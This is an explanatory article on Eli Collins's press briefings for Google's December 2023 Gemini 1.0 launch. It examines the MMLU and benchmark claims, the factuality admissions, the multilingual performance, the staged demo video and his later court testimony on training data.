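# Eli Collins's press briefings for the December 2023 launch of Gemini 1.0

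## The December 2023 briefings and the three Gemini models

Gemini 1.0 is a family of three AI models that Google announced on 6 December 2023. Ultra is the largest, Pro the middle one and Nano the smallest. Eli Collins, vice president of product at Google DeepMind, which built the models, was one of the executives who presented them to the press. He told reporters that Gemini had outscored human experts on a standard test for AI systems, admitted that it could still make things up, and took questions about a reported delay. Google made its boldest claims about Ultra, which it had not yet released, so reporters could not try it.

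According to TIME's *Google DeepMind Unveils Its Most Powerful AI Offering Yet*, Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, the laboratory it had bought in 2014, with its own research team, Google Brain. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, ran the combined division.

Collins had already helped introduce Google's chatbot Bard that year. On 21 March 2023 he and a colleague, Sissie Hsiao, signed the post that announced its opening to users in the US and the UK. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) called Bard an early experiment and showed one of its mistakes, a wrong scientific name for a houseplant. Collins, then a vice president of research, was blunter with WIRED, saying "it's not perfect, and it's gonna get things wrong occasionally". By December Hsiao was running Bard and Google Assistant, and Collins had moved to a product role. He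 continued to speak for Gemini after the launch, including in an interview on 13 February 2024 that The Wall Street Journal published as a recording, *How Google Is Accelerating Its AI Push* (2024).

### Language models, parameters and "multimodal"

A large language model is a program that produces text by prediction. In March, Hsiao and Collins described it as a "prediction engine" that responds to a prompt by selecting one word at a time from the words likely to come next. Always choosing the most likely word would make its answers uncreative, so its designers leave some room for chance. This procedure alone does not check sentences against the facts. Liedtke and O'Brien (2023) noted in *Google's Gemini AI launches to the public*, an Associated Press story, that such models are prone to hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

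A model's learning is stored in its parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training to improve its predictions. Nano came in two versions, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023). Google would not give the figures for Pro or Ultra. Models with more parameters can usually do more and cost more to run, though parameter count is only one measure of a model's complexity, as Liedtke and O'Brien pointed out.

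Google emphasized the word "multimodal" most. A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of data, and Gemini accepted text, images, audio, video and computer code. Some rival models could also handle images, but Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and Hassabis (2023) wrote in the launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini*, that engineers usually built such models by training separate components for each kind of data and stitching them together. They wrote that this method could work well for describing an image but less well for reasoning about it. Google instead trained Gemini on all these kinds of data from the start.

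In Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, Casey Newton describes watching a Google executive at the briefing upload a photo of a student's maths homework with the working written out. Gemini found the step where the student had gone wrong, explained the mistake and showed how to reach the right answer. A single model both read the page and followed the calculation.

In another example, the model watched a person in ordinary clothes imitate Keanu Reeves dodging bullets and correctly named the film as *The Matrix*. Albergotti (2023) reported in *Google takes on OpenAI with release of Gemini model* that Collins said the model had learned the scene from "copyright safe data" on the open web. The article does not explain the phrase, and it is hard to know what Collins meant.

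Google's videos need some caution as evidence. In the best known of them, Gemini appears to talk with a person and identify a sketch of a duck as it is being drawn. Popular Science's *Google announces Gemini, its ‘multimodal’ answer to ChatGPT* carries a correction stating that Google had given the model still images and written prompts, then edited the footage to look like a smooth conversation. Axios' *Google shows off Gemini, its latest bid to keep pace with OpenAI* (2023) reported that Gemini returned only text or code at launch, a narrower range than it accepted as input.

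### Google's position in December 2023

OpenAI, a San Francisco company backed by Microsoft, had released ChatGPT just over a year earlier. Its free version ran on GPT-3.5. In March 2023 OpenAI added the stronger GPT-4, which was the leading model by the end of the year. Albergotti wrote that, with few exceptions, companies working with AI called GPT-4 the clear winner, based more on their own use of it than on test scores.

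Google had been slow to respond, although it had done much of the underlying research. TIME reported that DeepMind had its own chatbot, Gopher, as early as December 2020 but chose not to release it because it often got facts wrong. When Google announced Bard in February 2023, the share price of its parent company, Alphabet, fell after analysts judged the chatbot inferior to its competitors. Commentators also considered PaLM 2, which Google released in May, weaker than GPT-4. Meanwhile, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November and Anthropic released version 2.1 of its Claude chatbot. Microsoft announced improvements to its assistant Copilot on 5 December, the day before Gemini's launch.

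Days before the launch, it looked as though Google would not release Gemini in 2023. Li's *Google delays Gemini launch from next week to January* summarised a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Pichai had postponed events for politicians and policymakers in California, New York and Washington after the model handled some non-English queries unreliably. SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly postpones launch of next-gen chatbot Gemini until early next year* (2023) was still reporting the delay on 3 December. Google announced Gemini that same week in a virtual briefing.

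The report was partly right, since Google did not release Ultra until 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts first Gemini generative AI model* (2023) later suggested that Google's decision to release the models in phases might explain the stories of a postponement. Several reporters at the briefings asked Collins about the delay.

### When Collins spoke, and how his words survive

Collins's briefing probably took place on Tuesday 5 December, the day before the public announcement. Fung and Thorbecke's CNN story, *Google launches Gemini, its most-advanced AI model yet*, quotes him from "a conference call Tuesday". A CNBC story, which survives as Newsio's *Google launches its largest and ‘most capable’ AI model, Gemini*, also places the executives' call on Tuesday. In articles dated 6 December, SiliconANGLE referred to a media briefing "yesterday", and Kantrowitz (2023), in *The Panel Reacts*,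 wrote that Google had shown reporters its demonstrations "yesterday".

Popular Science, by contrast, reports that Collins described Gemini as having "the most comprehensive safety evaluations" of any Google model at "the December 6 launch event". CNBC includes the same remark in its account of his answers to reporters, so Popular Science probably gave an earlier remark the date of the launch. A second session on the Wednesday remains possible. The other accounts give no date. The Associated Press story mentions "a virtual press conference", and Gizmodo's *Meet Gemini, the AI That Google Says Is Way, Way Better* mentions only "a press conference".

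Hsiao also spoke to reporters, mainly about Bard. Pichai and Hassabis gave Newton a separate interview a few hours after the Tuesday briefing, and many of their other quotations in the launch coverage come from their written announcement. Collins, Hsiao, Pichai and Hassabis often used the same phrases, so their statements are easy to confuse.

No transcript of the call appears to be public. The remaining record is a few dozen sentences that reporters printed, with the questions mostly paraphrased or missing, and reporters' accounts of the same point sometimes differ. When Newton asked whether Gemini had shown any new kinds of ability, Platformer gave the reply as "He basically told me, 'stay tuned.'" CNBC reported what looks like the same exchange and quoted Collins as saying "I suspect it does". Gizmodo also reported that Hsiao had announced a paid version of Bard, while CNBC reported her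 saying that Google had no details yet on making money from it. Direct quotations are therefore more reliable here than paraphrases, and remarks quoted independently by two outlets are more reliable still.

Some of what Collins said was prepared text, most clearly his statement that Google wanted Gemini to be "a helpful collaborator", whereas earlier systems had come across as clever software. Many readers saw the line second-hand in PYMNTS's *Google Sees Gemini AI Tool as a ‘Helpful Collaborator’*, which credits it to a report by Bloomberg News. Hassabis used almost the same sentence in the written announcement, but with "an expert helper or assistant" instead of a collaborator. Google had already used similar wording in its March post, which invited people to "collaborate with generative AI". The remark is therefore good evidence of how Google wished to present Gemini, but not of what Collins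 himself thought about it. His answers to questions, where he had to depart from the script, are more informative.

### Ultra, Pro and Nano

The rollout that Pichai and Hassabis announced was different for each size.

| Model | Intended use | Where it ran | Who could use it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | Highly complex tasks | Google's data centres | Selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts first; other developers and businesses in early 2024; the public through Bard Advanced, also in early 2024 |
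| Pro | A wide range of tasks | Google's data centres | Bard users from 6 December 2023; developers and businesses from 13 December |
| Nano | Tasks on the device itself | The Pixel 8 Pro, a Google phone | Pixel 8 Pro owners from 6 December; Android developers could sign up for an early preview |

Nano was small enough to work without sending anything to a data centre. Google made it by distillation, training a small model to imitate larger ones, and then stored each parameter in four bits to save memory. On the Pixel 8 Pro, it summarised recordings in the Recorder app and suggested replies to messages, at first only in WhatsApp and only for people using Google's keyboard.

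Pro was the model most people used. On launch day, Bard switched from PaLM 2 to a version of Pro that Google had tuned for the chatbot. The upgrade worked only in English, in more than 170 countries and territories. In *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini*, Hsiao (2023) told users that it would take text prompts at first, with other kinds of input to follow. The public therefore first used the model as a text chatbot, although Google was marketing it as multimodal. Developers and businesses could build on Pro a week later through Google's AI Studio and Vertex AI services.

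People in the UK and the EU could not use the new Bard at first. The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini AI won’t be available in Europe* (2023) attributed this to regulatory hurdles and noted that concerns about EU data protection law had also delayed the original Bard. Williams (2023), in *Google rolls out upgrade to AI chatbot Bard across UK*, reported that the new Bard was released in the UK on 21 December.

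Only selected testers could use Ultra while Google finished what it called trust and safety checks. Google planned to offer the model to the public through Bard Advanced, a more capable version of its Bard chatbot.

Google's two headline results, a score of 90.0% on the MMLU exam and record results on 30 of 32 benchmarks, were Ultra's, and Pichai and Hassabis named Ultra when citing them. In the quotations that Gizmodo printed, Collins credited them to "Gemini". He evidently meant Ultra, since he went on to call it "our largest and most capable A.I. model", but anyone who read the quotation and then opened Bard was using Pro, for which Google claimed much less. Hsiao wrote that Pro had beaten GPT-3.5 on six of eight benchmarks. According to CNBC, executives on the call repeated that Pro was ahead of GPT-3.5 and dodged questions about how it compared with GPT-4.

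Axios asked which model was behind the demonstrations and learned that Ultra had produced one of the most striking, in which Gemini looked at two balls of yarn and suggested things to knit, with pictures. Most of the others had used Pro, so Pro could do much of what impressed reporters, at least in examples that Google had picked. Newton thought Pro was Google's answer to GPT-3.5 and Ultra would be the real challenger to OpenAI's best model.

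No outsider could test that second comparison in December. Albergotti wrote that nobody would know whether the benchmark lead carried over to practical work until the companies that preferred GPT-4 could try Google's model. Fortune (2024) reported that Google released Ultra to the public as Gemini Advanced on 8 February 2024, about nine weeks after the launch.

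## The claim that Gemini beat human experts

Gizmodo's *Gemini is better than anything OpenAI has on deck* quotes Collins as saying that "with a score of over 90%" Gemini was "the first A.I. model to outperform human experts" on the MMLU benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models by score. He added that Gemini's performance "exceeds current state-of-the-art results on 30 out of 32" widely used benchmarks. Google's published figures support both claims, but the first is true under only one of the methods Google used to test Ultra.

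### What MMLU measures

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with 15,908 questions that students had gathered from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns about 25%.

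The questions vary widely in difficulty. One high-school maths question is how many whole numbers there are from 25 to 100, inclusive (the answer is 76). In a medical question, a man has low blood calcium after a thyroid operation, and the task is to identify which of four blood vessels the surgeons damaged. In a law question, a salesman ignores a warning sign, sets off an explosive buried in a driveway and wants compensation. The model only has to pick the right letter each time. A high score is evidence of broad knowledge and some reasoning, but not of the ability to do a doctor's or a lawyer's job.

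The 89.8% score for human experts is an estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues, based on the exams that supplied the questions. No group of experts took the test itself. Where they could, the researchers used the 95th-percentile score among people who took the original exam, which was about 87% for the medical licensing exam. Otherwise, they made what they called an "educated guess". The people who did answer MMLU questions for the paper were non-specialists hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and they scored 34.5%.

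The expert figure is demanding, since nobody is near the top in law, medicine and physics all at once, but it is also partly guesswork. Ultra scored 90.04%, 0.24 percentage points above that figure. On a test of about 14,000 questions, the difference is roughly 34 answers, and Ultra got about six more right than it needed to reach 90%. It would have been safer to say that Gemini had matched the estimate for experts than that it had outperformed them.

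### How Ultra reached 90%

Developers usually report MMLU scores "5-shot", meaning the model sees five solved examples before answering each question. Ultra scored 83.7% this way, about six points below the expert estimate.

To reach 90.04%, Google used a method of its own, which it named uncertainty-routed chain of thought. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Google's researchers explained the procedure in *Gemini*, the technical report, and it works as follows:

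1. The model answers the same question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. The answers can differ because the model's choice of words is partly random.
2. The tester counts the 32 answers and finds the most common one.
3. If enough of the 32 agree, that answer is final.
4. If too few agree, the tester ignores all 32 and uses the single answer that the model rates most likely when it replies directly, without written reasoning.

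Suppose that "enough" means more than half. If 20 of the 32 chains end in B, then B has 62.5% of the vote and is the final answer. If 11 end in B, nine in C, seven in A and five in D, then B still leads but has only 34%, so the final answer is the model's direct answer, which might be C. One half is only an illustration. Google chose the threshold for each model by testing on a separate set of validation questions.

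The method assumes that written reasoning can do more harm than good when a model keeps reaching different conclusions. Ultra's results fit this assumption surprisingly well. Its direct answers scored 84.0% and a plain vote among 32 chains scored 85.0%, but combining the two scored 90.0%.

Routing differs from direct answering only on questions where the chains agree, so the vote must have gained six points over direct answers there. It differs from a plain vote only where the chains disagree, so direct answers must have gained five points over the vote there. Written reasoning therefore helped Ultra a lot on some questions and hurt it almost as much on others, and the amount of agreement among the chains was a good guide to which questions it helped.

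Pichai and Hassabis wrote in the launch announcement that a "new benchmark approach" let Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions". This is a fair summary in plain language, but they don't mention the 32 attempts or that the usual method gave a score below the expert figure.

### Ultra against GPT-4

Google also ran OpenAI's GPT-4 through the new method, so it is possible to compare the two models in several ways.

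| Method | Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's own figure) | GPT-4 |
| Direct answer, in Google's comparison of methods | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4, barely |
| Plain vote among 32 chains | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 |
| Uncertainty-routed, 32 chains | 90.04% | 87.29% | Ultra |

Ultra scored higher than GPT-4 under only one of the four methods, which was also the only one where either model scored above 89.8%. Voting improved GPT-4's score, but the routing step didn't improve it further. GPT-4's lead at 5-shot may be slightly overstated, since the 86.4% came from OpenAI and Google measured only 84.2% when it tested GPT-4's direct answers itself. This suggests the two models were about level without written reasoning.

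Google's publicity gave a simpler picture. On its Gemini web page, Google set Ultra's 90.0% beside GPT-4's 5-shot score of 86.4%, with a footnote saying that the evaluations used different prompting techniques. Critics objected quickly. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* called the comparison flawed, and *Google's Multimodal Challenger*, an article from the AI teaching company DeepLearning.AI, called the achievement misleading. (The second article also states that Ultra saw 32 examples. It in fact made 32 attempts.)

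Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's technical leads, replied that the technical report compared the models on the same basis. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he pointed out that Ultra was still ahead when both models used the 32-chain method. This was correct, and Google had disclosed the less flattering scores in the same table. The mismatch in methods increased Ultra's lead only from about 2.7 points to 3.6.

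The more serious problem is that Google's web page did not mention that GPT-4 was ahead under the usual method. The Decoder, a technology news site, made this point about the scores that Google "does not put on the big stage". Fortune (2023) reported simply that the white paper showed Gemini's most capable version outperforming GPT-4 on multiple-choice exams.

SiliconANGLE and CNBC both found executives reluctant to discuss GPT-4 at the briefing, but Google was handing out a chart that, according to Gizmodo, put Ultra ahead of GPT-4 in almost every category. Collins did not name GPT-4 in either of his two statements, although anyone who follows the field would have understood "state-of-the-art" to include it.

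Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, did the same, publishing a series of rising MMLU scores for GPT-4 that it obtained with increasingly elaborate prompting. Google had been able to test GPT-4, but Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* objected that Microsoft had no access to Ultra and so could not try the same prompts on it, which made a fair comparison impossible.

### The 30 records

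Collins's second claim covers a wide range of tests. Google counted records on 10 of 12 text benchmarks, all nine for images, all six for video and all five for speech. The two exceptions were HellaSwag, a common-sense test on which GPT-4 scored 95.3% and Ultra 87.8%, and WikiLingua, a multilingual summarising test on which Google's older PaLM 2 slightly outscored Ultra.

Google deserves some credit for how it reported the HellaSwag result. Its researchers found that a little extra training on web pages related to the test raised Ultra's score to 96.0%, but they reported the lower score Ultra got without it. They also warned that a model's training data can easily affect benchmark results.

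Google had not yet tested Ultra on audio, so the smaller Pro model set all five speech records. The launch announcement and the introduction to the technical report were therefore wrong to credit all 30 records to Ultra. Collins, perhaps unintentionally, was more accurate in saying only "Gemini".

That leaves 27 benchmarks that Ultra won and 25 on which Google counted a record. Three of the 25 need a qualification. On two image tests, one about science diagrams and the other about ordinary photographs, an older Google model, PaLI-X, scored higher. Google did not count its scores because PaLI-X had received special training for those tests and Ultra had not. This is a reasonable way to compare general models, but most people would not call it beating the best existing result. On a third test, captioning videos in Chinese, Google listed no earlier score. A strict count therefore gives Ultra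 22 wins over the best earlier result in Google's tables, including MMLU with the routed method.

Many of the wins on text were also narrow. Ultra beat GPT-4 by 53.2% to 52.9% on a set of competition maths problems and by 83.6% to 83.1% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Its lead was larger on images, where it scored 59.4% to GPT-4's 56.8% on college-level questions about pictures when each model had one attempt. Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models* concluded that Google's own numbers showed "only an incremental improvement over GPT-4", which seems about right for text.

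### Pro against GPT-3.5

Bard's users had Gemini Pro, which scored 71.8% on MMLU at 5-shot, far below Ultra, GPT-4 and the expert estimate. Google claimed that Pro beat GPT-3.5 on six of eight benchmarks, including two that Hsiao named: MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

Outsiders could check this claim. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of Pro, run through Google's service for developers between 11 and 22 December. The researchers, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, compared it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, an open model, on ten sets of tasks. They gave every model the same prompts, marked the answers the same way and published their code. They also consulted the Gemini team and used its suggested prompts where these worked better for all the models.

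| Benchmark | Pro (Google) | GPT-3.5 (Google) | Pro (Akter and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Akter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5-shot | 71.8% | 70% | 65.2% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 86.5% | 57.1% | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| BIG-Bench-Hard, reasoning | 75.0% | 66.6% | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| HumanEval, writing Python code | 67.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 74.4% |

The winner changes on all four, partly because Google had again mixed its methods. On GSM8K, it compared Pro's score from a vote among 32 answers with a 5-shot score for GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, Google's figure for GPT-3.5 was 26 points lower than the one Akter and colleagues measured, so it was probably an old published score for an earlier version of the model.

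Akter and colleagues concluded that Pro was close to GPT-3.5 Turbo but slightly worse on every English-language task, though the gap in coding was larger than "slightly" suggests. GPT-4 Turbo was well ahead of both, with 80.5% on MMLU, and even Mixtral beat Pro on that test with 68.8%. In translation, Pro narrowly led GPT-3.5 Turbo in the languages where it did not block its responses, but across all the languages tested it scored 21.7 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 40.0.

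The researchers also examined why Pro lost marks. On MMLU it chose option D far too often, which suggested to them that Google had not trained it much on multiple-choice questions. Pro's score fell from 65.2% to 62.1% when it wrote out its reasoning, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose to 70.1%. The researchers tried only one chain of reasoning per question, because sampling many would have cost much more and might not be practical for many users. Their test therefore did not repeat Google's best method for Pro, which took a vote among eight chains and scored 79.13%.

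Google's safety filters do not explain why Pro came second, because the researchers switched them off for the main comparison. With the filters on, Pro responded to only 28% of the questions about human sexuality and 85% of those about moral scenarios. The researchers attributed the gap between their MMLU scores and Google's to the wording of the prompts.

This is limited evidence about Bard, because Google had tuned Bard's version of Pro separately. Google also improved it quickly. Before Ultra came out, The Decoder reported that a newer Pro model in Bard had taken second place in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from competing chatbots, behind GPT-4 Turbo and ahead of two older versions of GPT-4. That was a much better result than anything Akter and colleagues had found, but it came from a different model and a different kind of test, so it is not evidence that Google's December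 figures were right.

### Errors in the test itself

Scores on MMLU rose faster than expected. The best score in 2020 was 48.9%, and GPT-3, the largest model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, scored 43.9%. By 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla had reached 67.6%. Its developers noted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this already beat an expert forecast of 63.4% for June 2023. According to The Decoder, Pichai said at Gemini's launch that scores of 30% to 40% had been standard just two years earlier. That range was too low, but scores had risen quickly.

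Mistakes in the questions mattered more as scores approached 90%. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test was faulty. Some questions were unclear or had more than one right answer, and others had the wrong answer marked as correct. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that does not appear in it. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions checked. For example, one answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.

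An error rate of 6.49% is about 27 times Ultra's lead over the expert estimate. The errors may have lowered Ultra's score relative to that estimate, because a model that gives the right answer loses a mark when the answer key is wrong. The expert figure came largely from real exams, which presumably had better keys.

The faulty questions could also have helped Ultra if it had seen them before. Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the others, which they took as possible evidence of memorisation. They did not test Ultra, and Google had searched its training data for benchmark questions and removed the ones it found. Still, on a test with this many faults, a lead of 0.24 points is too small to settle whether Ultra beat human experts.

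The faulty questions changed how models ranked. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first when Gema and colleagues removed them. In other subjects, the sound questions left little room to measure further progress. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, for example, correctly answered all the sound questions about logical fallacies.

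## What Collins conceded and what he left unanswered

Collins was more cautious about truthfulness than about test scores. According to Liedtke and O'Brien, he said Google had made "a ton of progress" on factuality, its word for the accuracy of a model's statements, and that Gemini was its best model in that regard. He added, "But it's still, I would say, an unsolved research problem."

He made the same admission in the remarks that Fung and Thorbecke quoted, saying that large language models "are still capable of hallucinating", or stating falsehoods as fact. He also said that when Google built them into products like Bard, it had "additional techniques to improve the accuracy of responses". The evidence for this claim about the products is different from the evidence for his admission about the models.

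### How Google measured factuality

In *Gemini*, the technical report, Google's researchers describe training the model in three habits:

- **Answering from memory.** Asked a factual question without a source, such as who the prime minister of India is, the model should not invent an answer.
- **Attribution.** Asked to work from a document, it should stay faithful to that document.
- **Hedging.** Asked something unanswerable, such as a question with a false premise, it should admit that it cannot answer.

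Google trained the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its responses. It then compared versions of Gemini Pro with and without this extra training.

| Test | Pro without factuality training | Pro with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answers, mostly from memory (lower is better) | 7.9% | 3.4% |
| Attribution score | 40.2% | 59.7% |
| Accurate hedging | 0% | 69.3% |

People checked the first two sets of answers. The hedging result is the most striking, because Pro never hedged correctly without the training. After the training, it still failed about three times in ten.

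These figures support the claim of "a ton of progress", but they don't show that Gemini was Google's best model for factuality. They compare two versions of Gemini Pro, and the researchers gave no scores on these tests for PaLM 2 or Ultra.

Google did not publish the questions either, but other results in the same report suggest that they were fairly easy. The researchers gave Nano's scores on Natural Questions, a public set of real search queries, both as percentages and as fractions of Pro's scores. These figures imply that Pro got about 44% right from memory and 56% when it also had relevant documents. The marking is strict enough that a correct answer in unexpected words can be marked wrong, so not all of the answers from memory that lost the mark were false. Still, a 3.4% error rate might lead a user to expect a much higher score than 44%.

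The improvement with documents also suggests that by "additional techniques" Collins may have meant grounding, in which a chatbot looks up web pages and bases its answer on them. Google ran its factuality tests without search or other tools. Greg Durrett, an expert witness for the US government, testified in 2025 that Google's Gemini app used grounding for a substantial share of prompts. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), he considered this a "significant improvement" but still called untrustworthy output "one of the major limitations" of AI.

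### Early mistakes in Bard

Users began posting errors on the day Google switched Bard to Pro. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini AI launch marred by questions over capabilities* reported that user Victor de Lucca could not get a correct list of the 2023 Oscar winners. He complained that such questions "shouldn't be hard anymore with RAG", meaning retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents before it answers. Another user, Benjamin Netter, asked for a six-letter French word and received one with five letters, according to iThinkDiff. This was more a spelling error than a gap in knowledge, since language models read text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes it hard for them to count letters.

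A few examples from annoyed users cannot show how often Bard was wrong, and they are consistent with Google's own figure. At an error rate of 3.4%, someone who asks 20 questions has about an even chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

The Oscars mistake counts more against Collins's claim about products than against his claim about the model. The winners had been public since March, and a web search would have found them, so Bard's additional techniques either did not run or did not work. Google later said its precautions included a notice in the product to double-check responses.

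### Abilities Google had not yet found

Collins was also vague about whether Gemini could do anything that existing models could not. CNBC's story on Newsio quotes him as saying "I suspect it does," then reports that Google was still working to understand Ultra's novel capabilities.

A company can be unsure what its own model can do because engineers do not program the abilities one by one. They train the model to predict data, and it develops skills such as translating or finding bugs in code. The engineers have to discover those skills by testing. Google used more than 50 benchmarks to compare its models, but a benchmark can only measure an ability that somebody thought to test.

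What a model can do also depends on what engineers build around it. Google made AlphaCode 2 by tuning Pro on programming contests, generating a huge number of candidate programs and filtering out the bad ones. *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* reports that AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 contest problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Someone typing the same problems into Bard would not have seen Pro perform that well.

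Hassabis gave a fuller answer when Platformer asked him the question a few hours later. He expected "some new capabilities" and said the tests of Ultra were meant to find them as well as check its safety. The aims are connected because testers cannot judge whether an ability is dangerous until they know it exists. Neither man gave an example of a new ability, so Collins's answer is best read as a guess.

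Google's "hands-on" duck video seemed to show Gemini conversing live about what a camera saw. A Google spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had recorded the footage in advance and added the narration later, VentureBeat reported. *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) quotes Hsiao's defence at a Fortune conference on 11 December: "The video is completely real. All the prompts and the model responses are real." She said Google had shortened parts for brevity and had disclosed this. Her defence covers the content of the answers, but not the false impression that the model was following speech and video. Google eventually unlisted the video, according to a later edit to Bouchard's forum post, *Google DeepMind releases Gemini* (2023). None of the coverage connects Collins with making, presenting or defending the video.

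### Languages other than English

Reporters also asked about The Information's story that Gemini had trouble with some non-English queries. Collins told them Gemini was "actually, quite performant with regards to multilingual capabilities", according to Gizmodo.

Google's results support him on Ultra but much less on Pro.

| Test | Ultra | Pro | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from English | 74.8 | 71.5 | 73.6 | 72.2 |
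| Translation into English | 73.9 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 73.4 |
| Grade-school maths in several languages | 79.0 | 63.5 | 74.5 | 74.7 |

The translation scores come from BLEURT, an automatic measure of how close a translation is to a human one. Ultra beat GPT-4 when translating from English and narrowly lost in the other direction. It also beat PaLM 2 on languages with very little written material online, such as Quechua and North Ndebele, though both models scored low (27.0 and 25.3, on a different scale).

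Pro, however, scored lower than PaLM 2, the model it replaced in Bard, on all three tests in the table, including by 11 points in maths. Google tested the largest PaLM 2, though, and Bard may have used a smaller one. If Google had switched Bard to Pro in every language on launch day, some users might well have found Bard worse.

Pro did better with speech. Its error rate across 62 languages was 7.6%, against 17.6% for OpenAI's Whisper, though Google had trained Pro on material from the same collection as the test. Without that material, Pro's error rate was 15.8%, still slightly lower than Whisper's.

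These averages can't show whether The Information was right, because its story was about reliability on *some* queries, and a model can translate well on average while failing badly in particular languages. Pro's blocked responses in the tests by Akter and colleagues show how uneven a model can be across languages.

Liedtke and O'Brien reported that the new Bard started in English only, but that executives assured reporters Gemini would have no problem moving into other languages. A later edition of *Gemini* says Google gave the developers' version extra training on non-English conversations, "effectively adapting the original English model for use in various languages". People wrote some of the examples, and software translated others from English. Google filtered out requests that made no sense in translation, such as one for a poem about apples in iambic pentameter.

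This suggests how Collins and The Information could both have been right. Gemini had learned from text in many languages, but Google first taught it how to respond to users in English. Collins may have been talking about the training on text, while the problem with queries came from the training on how to respond.

### The question about general intelligence

In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had made progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a model called Q*, which could reportedly solve basic maths problems. AGI has no agreed definition. Gizmodo used the term to mean AI that is smarter than humans, and asked Collins whether Gemini's results in maths were a sign of progress towards it.

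Collins said he had not seen the details of OpenAI's work and so couldn't comment on it. He then pointed to Google's progress in "multimodal reasoning as well as advanced reasoning in mathematics". He did not say whether Google had made progress towards AGI.

Ultra was much better at maths than Google's earlier model, PaLM 2, scoring 53.2% on one set of competition problems where PaLM 2 had scored 34.4%. Its lead over OpenAI's GPT-4 was slight. On 150 problems from recent American competitions, Ultra solved 32% and GPT-4 solved 30%, a difference of about three problems. Google's researchers also cautioned that language models still struggled with logical deduction and with understanding causes, even when they did well in exams.

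Hassabis was more forthcoming with Platformer. He listed planning and longer context windows (the amount of material a model can consider at once) among the abilities that "AGI-level systems" would need and that current systems, which would include Gemini 1.0, lacked.

### Size, cost and training data

Collins told reporters that Google would publish a technical paper the next day but would leave out the parameter count. Google decided how much data to use for its largest models by following DeepMind's Chinchilla research, which links the best amount of training data to the number of parameters. An outsider who knew the parameter count could therefore have estimated the amount of training data, and then used both figures to estimate the computing power Google had needed.

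He was more willing to talk about cost, although he gave no figures. CNBC reported him as saying that Ultra was significantly cheaper to serve to users, even though it was Google's largest model. "It's not just more capable, it's more efficient," he said. The article does not name the model he was comparing it with, presumably an earlier one from Google. The technical paper describes Ultra as "efficiently serveable at scale" on Google's own chips and attributes this to the model's design, but gives no price or speed.

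Even if the claim is true, it does not apply to Ultra's best-known result, its 90% score on MMLU. To get that score, Ultra wrote 32 attempts at each question, which takes far more computation than giving one answer.

One figure supports Collins's related claim that Google was getting better at training models efficiently. In the largest training run, machines spent 97% of the time on useful new work, up from 85%, mainly because Google had found a faster way to recover from hardware failures. That is about 14% more useful work in the same time.

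In its very short description of the training data, *Gemini* lists web documents, books, code, images, audio and video, and mentions filters for quality and safety. It does not name the sources or give the amount of data. Collins came closest to describing the sources when he used the phrase "copyright safe data", which he did not explain.

He disclosed a little more under oath on 2 May 2025. Google had called him as a witness in the trial over remedies, after a US court ruled that it had illegally monopolised online search. He testified that when publishers opted out of AI training, the opt-out applied only to Google DeepMind. Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out* reports that a government lawyer asked whether Google's search division could train Gemini further on the material those publishers had withheld. Collins replied, "Correct — for use in search."

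The lawyer then produced an internal document from August 2024 showing that Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens, or snippets of text, because of opt-outs. Judge Amit Mehta asked whether Google had removed half the material because of publishers' choices, and Collins confirmed it.

The US Department of Justice went further in its written filing, arguing that the Google Common Corpus, a collection Google used to train Gemini models, contained signals from Google's search engine "derived from aggregated user behavior". The department quoted an internal Google document and cited Collins's testimony that DeepMind had studied the value of such signals. Google disputed the government's account of its data. When a lawyer asked Collins in court whether Google had ever built a model from search data, an experiment that Hassabis had considered in a written comment, he answered, "Not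 that I'm aware."

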